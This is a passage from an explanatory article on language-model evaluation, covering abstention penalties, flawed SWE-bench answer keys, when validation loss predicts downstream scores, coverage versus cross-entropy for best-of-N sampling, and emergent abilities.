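This is above zero exactly when *c* is greater than *t*, so a model gets the best expected score by following the instructions.

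| Threshold *t* | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score of an answer with 60% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 |

(The paper gives the penalty for a threshold of 0.75 as 2, but its formula gives 3.)

Several national exams and some tests of hallucination penalize wrong answers or have done so, including earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues add that the threshold should appear in the instructions and that established benchmarks should adopt the scheme. If the threshold is hidden, a model that abstains often does better under a strict penalty and one that rarely abstains does better under a mild penalty, so the ranking depends on a number that was not in the models' instructions. If the threshold is stated, the same model can do best at every level by adjusting when it abstains.

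Researchers could also test whether a model adjusts correctly by comparing its right and wrong answers at several thresholds. Kalai and colleagues call this ability behavioural calibration. The test doesn't require the model to state a probability or researchers to add up the probabilities of every possible wording of an answer.

Ordinary calibration scores don't penalize false answers given with suitably low confidence. Humanity's Last Exam reports how well models' stated confidence matches their accuracy. A model that answered every question falsely and stated 0% confidence each time would have a perfect calibration score, but many users would still read the false answers.

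One objection to the proposal is that the thresholds are arbitrary. The right penalty depends on how much harm a mistake would do, which differs between a medical dose and a quiz question. Kalai and colleagues accept this but argue that grading can still be objective as long as everyone knows the threshold.

A strict penalty can also make a score hard to interpret. At a threshold of 0.9, a model that answers every question and is right 90% of the time has an average score of 0, the same as a model that always responds "I don't know". The score combines how often a model can answer correctly with how well it predicts whether its answers will be right, much as log loss combines accuracy with confidence. Reporting the shares of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions would distinguish the two models.

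The scheme also counts all mistakes as equally bad and allows only one way of expressing uncertainty. A person might say "sometime in autumn" instead of naming a date, or ask what the question means. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that three categories are too few. Long answers are even harder to score, because a biography with one wrong date and one that is wrong throughout would both count as errors.

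A search engine may help a model find more of the answers, but if the search finds nothing useful, right-or-wrong grading still rewards guessing.

### Faulty tests and answer keys

All of this assumes that the benchmark's answer key is correct. A wrong entry in the key causes a correct answer to be marked wrong and an answer with the same mistake to be marked right. If 5% of the entries are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 95%, and a model can only score higher by giving false answers.

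Tests of computer code can reject solutions that work, even though they seem safer because they run the model's solution and check what it does. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real software problems, and a solution counts as correct if it passes the tests for that problem. A working solution can fail when a test requires something that the problem description doesn't mention, such as a particular function name.

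In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 problems from this benchmark that models often failed to solve, and found that at least 59.4% of them had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark. The rate among the other 362 is probably much lower, because OpenAI selected problems with many failures. But flawed tests matter most on the problems that good models fail, since those problems distinguish the models. As models solve more of the valid problems, bad tests cause a growing share of their remaining failures, and a small lead on the leaderboard may no longer reflect better programming.

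The audit found that scores could also be too high, because leading models had seen some of the problems during training and could pass by remembering a solution. A remembered solution may even pass a flawed test that an equally good new solution would fail, because the remembered one reproduces details that the test happens to require. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

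## When lower loss predicts better task performance

Developers often compare models, training settings and datasets by validation loss, expecting the model with the lower loss to do better on tasks. They do this because testing task performance directly requires good tests and answer keys, and small or half-trained models get most hard questions wrong. Several large studies support the expectation, but others have found cases where it fails.

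### Evidence that loss tracks benchmark scores

A model's total surprisal on a text, in bits, is the size to which a program could compress the text using the model's probabilities. In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured how well 31 public base models compress recent web pages, computer code and mathematics papers, in bits per character. They used about 100 million characters of each type of text and gave every model the same 1,900 tokens of context. They compared the results with the models' scores on 12 benchmarks of knowledge and common sense, coding and mathematics.

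The correlation between average bits per character and average score was −0.93, and a straight line predicted the average score with a typical error of 3.1 points. Within each of the three areas, the correlation was about −0.95. Only the 19 general-purpose models were run on all the tests, because the others specialize in code or mathematics.

Loss predicts task performance better when it is measured on text that suits the task. Huang and colleagues found a much weaker correlation when they compared mathematics scores with the compression of web pages, or knowledge scores with the compression of code. For MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, the correlation was −0.89 with web pages and −0.93 with textbooks. They also left three Qwen models out of the mathematics fit, because unusually low surprisal on the benchmark questions suggested that these models had trained on them.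 Leaving them out strengthens the correlation, since the Qwen models generally scored above the fitted line, but the reason for excluding them didn't depend on their scores.

The models also covered a wide range of ability, which makes a strong correlation more likely. If a line predicts scores with a typical error of 3 points, the correlation has a strength of about 0.96 when the predicted scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, but only 0.55 when their standard deviation is 2 points. The result is therefore weak evidence about two models with nearly the same loss.

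In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens, using the same training text, tokenizer and architecture. They tested checkpoints saved during training on 12 English and Chinese benchmarks. The correlation between loss and score was −0.99 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. The weakest of the 12 correlations was −0.83, on a Chinese translation of GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems.

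Loss and scores both improve during almost any training run, which makes such high correlations less impressive. The better evidence is that all three models followed the same curve. A small model trained for a long time and a large model trained briefly got about the same scores when they had the same loss. Another 28 models, trained from scratch on 33 to 500 billion tokens, largely showed the same pattern.

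*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) reports a similar pattern for models trained on repeated or paraphrased text. The models had 14 million to 600 million parameters. Some were trained on each document once, some on repeated documents, and some also on paraphrases written by another model. Average accuracy on five benchmarks followed the same curve against validation loss regardless of the training method. On harder benchmarks such as GSM8K, models this small score close to chance, so the researchers measured the surprisal of the correct answers instead. That part of the result compares one likelihood with another and doesn't show that the models could produce the answers.

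### Equal loss with unequal results

In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) trained models to almost identical losses on artificial sentences generated from a random grammar. Because they used this grammar, they knew that the lowest possible loss was 3.196 and could train models almost down to it. The models filled in masked words instead of predicting the next one. To find out what each model had learned, the researchers trained a simple linear classifier to predict hidden grammatical categories from the model's internal features.

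| Model | Loss | Accuracy on task A | Accuracy on task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Training designed to give poor features | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Lookup table of the true probabilities | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The lookup table, a hypothetical model whose features are the correct probabilities, has the lowest possible loss but the least useful features. The features of larger models were also up to 6.9 points better than those of smaller models with almost the same loss. Accuracy kept rising after the loss had stopped falling.

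Liu and colleagues connect these differences to flatness, meaning how little the loss rises when the weights change slightly. Even at the lowest possible loss, each training example pushes the weights a little, because the word that occurs is partly random. They prove that, under certain assumptions, these pushes gradually move the weights towards flatter regions. In their experiments, flatter models had more useful features.

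If two models give the same probabilities to every text, they also get the same scores on any test that uses only their output. Liu and colleagues could find a difference because they trained a classifier on the models' features. Their result is therefore relevant to fine-tuning, which also builds on a model's features, but much less relevant to the prompted tests that Du and colleagues used. Du and colleagues add that large language models are generally far from their lowest possible loss.

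Smaller mismatches between loss and task performance also occur with ordinary training text. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) compared two networks trained on the same 250 billion tokens. The one with 64 wide layers had a significantly lower training loss than the one with 256 narrow layers, but did slightly worse on tasks. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) varied weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero during training. Lower loss usually meant better reasoning after fine-tuning, but the weight decay value with the lowest loss didn't always give the best final model.

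### Task trends that do not extrapolate

Developers would like to train a few small models, fit a curve of task score against loss, and use it to predict a much larger model's score. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study to see how often this could work. Only 18 (39%) followed a smooth, predictable curve. As loss fell on the other 28, scores either got worse, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much to fit, or had no visible trend.

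The choice of validation text could reverse a comparison between training datasets. HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose sensible endings for everyday passages. Models trained on C4 (a collection of web pages) and on RedPajama (a broader mixture) followed the same curve of HellaSwag score against loss when the researchers measured loss on C4. When they measured loss on computer code, the C4 models scored much higher at the same loss. This is probably because RedPajama contains more code, and training on code lowers the loss on code without necessarily improving HellaSwag scores.

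Results on the same task could also differ between studies. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell in one study but followed a clean curve in another, which used a different number of answer options. BoolQ had no trend in the second study, but only because that study's models covered too small a range of losses.

The 39% comes from one set of models and benchmarks, so it is not an estimate for tasks in general. It is still hard to reconcile with using loss to forecast individual tasks. Huang and colleagues and Qin and colleagues relied mostly on average scores, in which irregularities in separate tasks can cancel out.

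### Longer pre-training and later fine-tuning

A better base model doesn't always make a better final model after further training. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, to follow instructions. The base model kept improving up to 3 trillion training tokens. After fine-tuning, however, the 3-trillion-token version was about 2% worse on several standard benchmarks than the 2.3-trillion-token version.

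The public checkpoints came from a single training run in which the learning rate (the size of each weight update) fell over time, so they differed in learning rate as well as amount of training. To separate these two factors, Springer and colleagues trained separate models with 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens, lowering the learning rate to zero each time. They then added random noise of a fixed size to the weights. The longer a model had trained, the more the noise raised its perplexity.

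More training might lower a model's loss from 3.00 to 2.95 nats, but also make a fixed change to the weights raise the loss by 0.12 instead of 0.05. After that change, the model trained longer has the higher loss, 3.07 compared with 3.05. Springer and colleagues observed this pattern when they added noise to the weights and when they fine-tuned at a high enough learning rate. A lower learning rate reduces the increase in loss but can prevent the model from learning the new task.

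The problem did not appear in OLMo-7B, which was also trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. That is about 430 tokens per parameter, whereas OLMo-1B began to get worse at about 2,500. If the problem depends on this ratio, the larger model may not have trained for long enough to show it, but the experiments do not establish this.

### Why the studies disagree

| Study | What varied between models | How the researchers tested them | Was loss a good guide? |
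|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Developer, size, data and tokenizer | Prompts, with averaged scores | Yes, over a wide range |
| Du and colleagues | Size and amount of training | Prompts | Yes, below a threshold on hard tasks |
| Qin and colleagues | Size, repetition and paraphrasing | Accuracy and surprisal of answers, averaged | Yes |
| Liu and colleagues | Size, training method and duration | Classifier on internal features, or fine-tuning | No, near the lowest possible loss |
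| Lourie and colleagues (2025) | Size, data and experimental set-up | Separate tasks | Often not |
| Springer and colleagues | Amount of training | Fine-tuning or noise | Not after very long training |

Training data account for part of the disagreement. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) found that the relationship between a model's loss on one text and its loss on other texts and tasks depended mainly on the training data. Model size, tokenizer, optimizer settings and even the type of network generally made little difference. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) use the term "perplexity–capability correspondence" for the resulting rule that models trained on the same data have the same abilities when they have the same perplexity. Their method assumes this rule, so it does not test the rule further.

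Huang and colleagues found a strong correlation even though their models had different training data. This may be because large developers used broadly similar mixtures of web pages, code and books, and the models' differences in ability were much larger than the effects of the data. The deep and narrow network in *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* is a minor exception to the rule, since it had the same training data as the network it was compared with.

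The other main difference is whether the model changes between measuring its loss and testing it. Prompted tests use the same probabilities that the loss measures. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so performance afterward also depends on the model's features and on how easily the changes damage what it has already learned.

### Coverage and success over several samples

A program that can check answers, for instance by running tests on code, can draw several responses from a model and keep one that passes. This is best-of-N sampling, and pass@N is the share of problems for which at least one of N responses is right. If the model gives right responses a total probability p, the chance of success is:

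P(at least one right response) = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If each response has probability p of being good, the chance that at least one of N independent responses is good is at least 63% when p is 1/N, but at most 1% when p is a hundredth of that. Best-of-N therefore works only on problems where good responses have a probability of roughly 1/N or more.

Suppose there are 100 problems, each with one right response. Model A gives the right response a probability of 10% on every problem. Model B gives it 90% on 98 problems and 2⁻⁵⁰⁰ on the other two.

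| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy on the right responses | 3.3 bits | 10.1 bits |
| Success with one try | 10% | 88% |
| Success with 16 tries | 81% | 98% |
| Success with 100 tries | over 99.9% | 98% |

Someone choosing by cross-entropy would pick A, although B does far better with one try or 16. Two problems account for 10 of B's 10.1 bits. A response with probability 2⁻⁵⁰⁰ is no worse in practice than one with probability 2⁻⁵⁰, since neither will ever appear in a sample, but it adds ten times as much to the loss. A is ahead from 38 tries on, because it can solve every problem and B effectively cannot solve the last two.

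Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, define a measure that takes the number of tries into account. Let π be the distribution of responses in the data and q the model's distribution. For a prompt x and a response y drawn from the data, the coverage profile is:

Cov_N = P[ π(y | x) / q(y | x) ≥ N ]

The coverage profile is the share of real responses to which the model gives at most 1/N of their true probability, so lower values are better. The KL divergence is the average, over real responses, of the logarithm of the true probability divided by the model's probability.

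In the example, the data always contain the right response, so π is 1 and A's ratio is 10 everywhere. A's Cov₈ is 100% and its Cov₂₀ is 0%, while B's are both 2%. Chen and colleagues prove that a low Cov value is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N to succeed, up to a constant factor in the number of samples. This factor matters here because A still fails on 12% of problems after 20 tries, even though its Cov₂₀ is zero.

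The data also have to contain good responses. A model that covers its training data perfectly could still fail on a task the data don't include.

### Why coverage can improve faster than cross-entropy

A low KL divergence guarantees good coverage, but the guarantee is weak. With the divergence in nats:

Cov_N ≤ KL(π‖q) / ln(N/e)

Model B has a divergence of 7.03 nats, so this bound guarantees a failure of coverage of at most 2% only when N reaches about 10¹⁵³, although the true value is already 2% at N = 2. The bound is even less useful for long responses, because the divergence adds up over tokens. At 0.01 nats per token, a 1,000-token response has a divergence of 10 nats, and N must be about 10⁴⁴ for the bound to guarantee a failure of coverage of at most 10%.

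The two measures can differ widely when a response is rare. Suppose a response occurs once in 1,000 examples and a model trains on 500. The response has a 61% chance of being absent from the training data. If it is absent, a model that copies the observed frequencies gives it zero probability. The divergence is then infinite, even though the model misses only 0.1% of real responses.

Chen and colleagues' main theorem shows why training on cross-entropy can produce good coverage even when the divergence is large. If the model leaves a training response uncovered, giving it at most 1/N of its true probability, its log-likelihood on that response is at least ln N below that of the true distribution. This minimum gap is 6.9 nats when N is 1,000 and 13.8 when N is a million. If the true distribution is among those the model could represent, the best-fitting model's total log-likelihood on the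 training data is at least as high as the true distribution's, so it has to make up these gaps on other responses. It can do so only by fitting accidental patterns in the training data, and it can gain only a limited amount that way, which limits how many responses it can leave uncovered.

The argument doesn't depend on how far below 1/N a probability is, so a few extremely improbable responses cannot dominate the result as they dominate B's loss. For a simple class of linear models, Chen and colleagues show that the divergence can grow in proportion to response length, while coverage hardly depends on length. One part of the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/ln N, but the other, which allows for responses missing from the data, does not shrink in the same way.

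These results apply to the best-fitting model, which real training may not find. Chen and colleagues found that with ordinary gradient descent on the linear models, coverage could still get worse with length. Rescaling each gradient by its size removed this dependence. Their measure of a model class's complexity is also conservative for large networks, so the theorem explains a tendency but does not predict actual success rates.

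One test of this idea used an artificial graph-reasoning task for which the true probabilities could be computed. Divergence at the end of training grew with response length, but coverage did not. During training, divergence kept falling while coverage sometimes got worse. The two measures predicted pass@N about equally well for small N, but coverage predicted it better for large N.

The loss can improve while coverage gets worse. Suppose further training turns A into a model that gives the right response a probability of 90% on 90 problems and one in a million on the other 10. The loss falls from 3.3 to 2.1 bits, and success with one try rises from 10% to 81%, but success with 64 tries falls from 99.9% to 90%.

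We can't calculate the coverage profile directly for real text, because π is unknown. Distillation is an exception, because the training responses come from another model whose probabilities are available. For other cases, Chen and colleagues propose choosing a checkpoint by a tournament that compares the candidates with one another. A checkpoint does badly if another candidate gives many held-out responses at least N times as much probability.

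With a threshold of 8, B would beat A because B gives nine times as much probability to 98 of the 100 responses. With a threshold of 16, a factor of nine is too small to count, so A would win. On the graph task, the tournament chose checkpoints with better pass@N than the checkpoint with the lowest divergence. The tournament has not yet been shown to work on large models and ordinary text.

### How fine-tuning can reduce success over many samples

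Another 2025 paper, *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute*, by Feng Chen and colleagues, reports a similar conflict in mathematical reasoning, where pass@N could fall as they continued fine-tuning on cross-entropy. They attribute this to overconfidence, because a model that puts nearly all its probability on one answer gains little from more attempts.

Suppose a model's top answer is right on half of new problems. Early in fine-tuning, the model assigns its top answer a probability of 50%, and when that answer is wrong, it assigns the right one 10%. After many more passes through the training problems, it assigns its top answer 99%, and when that answer is wrong, it assigns the right one 0.2%.

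| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Success with one try | 30% | 50% |
| Success with 16 tries | 91% | 52% |
| Loss on new problems | 2.2 bits | 4.5 bits |

The model's most likely answers are the same, and it has only stopped producing the alternatives, so it has not learned to solve any new kind of problem. The loss on new problems reveals the overconfidence, but a developer who watched only the training loss and one-try accuracy would think that training was still helping.

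Feng Chen and colleagues propose training directly for success over N samples:

loss = −ln[ 1 − (1 − p)^N ]

With N = 1, this loss is ordinary cross-entropy. With N = 16, a right answer with a probability of 1% gets 93% of the gradient that cross-entropy would give it, while one with a probability of 50% gets only 0.02%. Training therefore stops raising the probability of answers the model would almost certainly produce in 16 tries. This is useful only if something can pick out the right answer, because someone who reads a single response would prefer the more confident model trained with cross-entropy.

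### Why a smooth loss can come with sudden jumps in scores

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so it can't be predicted by extrapolating the smaller models' scores. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many apparent jumps in ability come from the choice of metric, because all-or-nothing scoring, such as exact match, gives no credit for nearly correct answers.

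If an answer has 50 tokens and the model has the same loss on each, the probability of getting the whole answer right is e^(−50 × loss).

| Loss per token | Probability of each right token | Probability of a fully right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 nats | 82% | 0.005% |
| 0.10 nats | 90% | 0.7% |
| 0.05 nats | 95% | 8% |
| 0.02 nats | 98% | 37% |
| 0.01 nats | 99% | 61% |

The loss falls steadily, but the score on a 100-question test would stay near zero for the first two rows and then climb quickly. Allowing more tries per question can reveal progress earlier. At a loss of 0.10 nats, 100 independent tries would have a 49% chance of including at least one fully right answer.

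Scoring by accuracy cannot explain every jump in performance. In Du and colleagues' experiments, scores on MMLU, the Chinese exam benchmark C-Eval and both versions of GSM8K stayed near chance until the training loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to rise. On the two exam benchmarks, the threshold remained even when the researchers replaced accuracy with the probability of the right option, which can show gradual progress.

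They also tried the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors of a model's stated probabilities. It improved before the threshold, but that improvement can be misleading. With four options, a model that always puts all its probability on one random option averages 1.5, and one that gives each option 25% scores 0.75. The second model is better calibrated but no better at identifying the right answer. Before the threshold, no model scored better than 0.75.

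The training loss is an average over all kinds of text, so it can fall smoothly while the surprisal of exam answers stays flat and then drops. Du and colleagues suspect that the delay is related to task difficulty. They did not repeat the check with gradual metrics on GSM8K, so all-or-nothing scoring could still explain part of the jump there. The value of 2.2 is specific to their training text and tokenizer, so it isn't a threshold for other models.

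### When the loss is a sound guide

Loss is most reliable for comparing models that were trained on the same data and that people will prompt without further training. The held-out text used to measure it should resemble the tasks. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) describes loss as a standard way to select models and decide when to stop training, but warns that more pre-training data may not improve performance predictably if the task data differ substantially from the training data.

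The difference in loss should also be large compared with the usual scatter of scores around the curve, and it should come from the models themselves rather than from careless tuning. Lourie and colleagues' 2026 experiments tested different combinations of settings, such as the learning rate, on models of 4 to 34 million parameters. Trying 4 combinations at each size was too few to reveal any regular relationship between size and loss, but with 256 the relationship was clear and accurate. Small models were especially sensitive to their settings. Only 7.9% of combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A new design that beats an old one at small scale may therefore just have had better settings.

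If developers plan to fine-tune the model, they should fine-tune several checkpoints and compare them, because the checkpoint with the lowest loss may not be the best starting point. If they plan to draw many samples, they should measure pass@N at the number of samples they expect to use. To forecast performance on a particular task, they need models that score above chance on it and cover a wide enough range of losses to show a trend. While models still score at chance, the surprisal of correct answers can show progress but not when the models will start getting them right.
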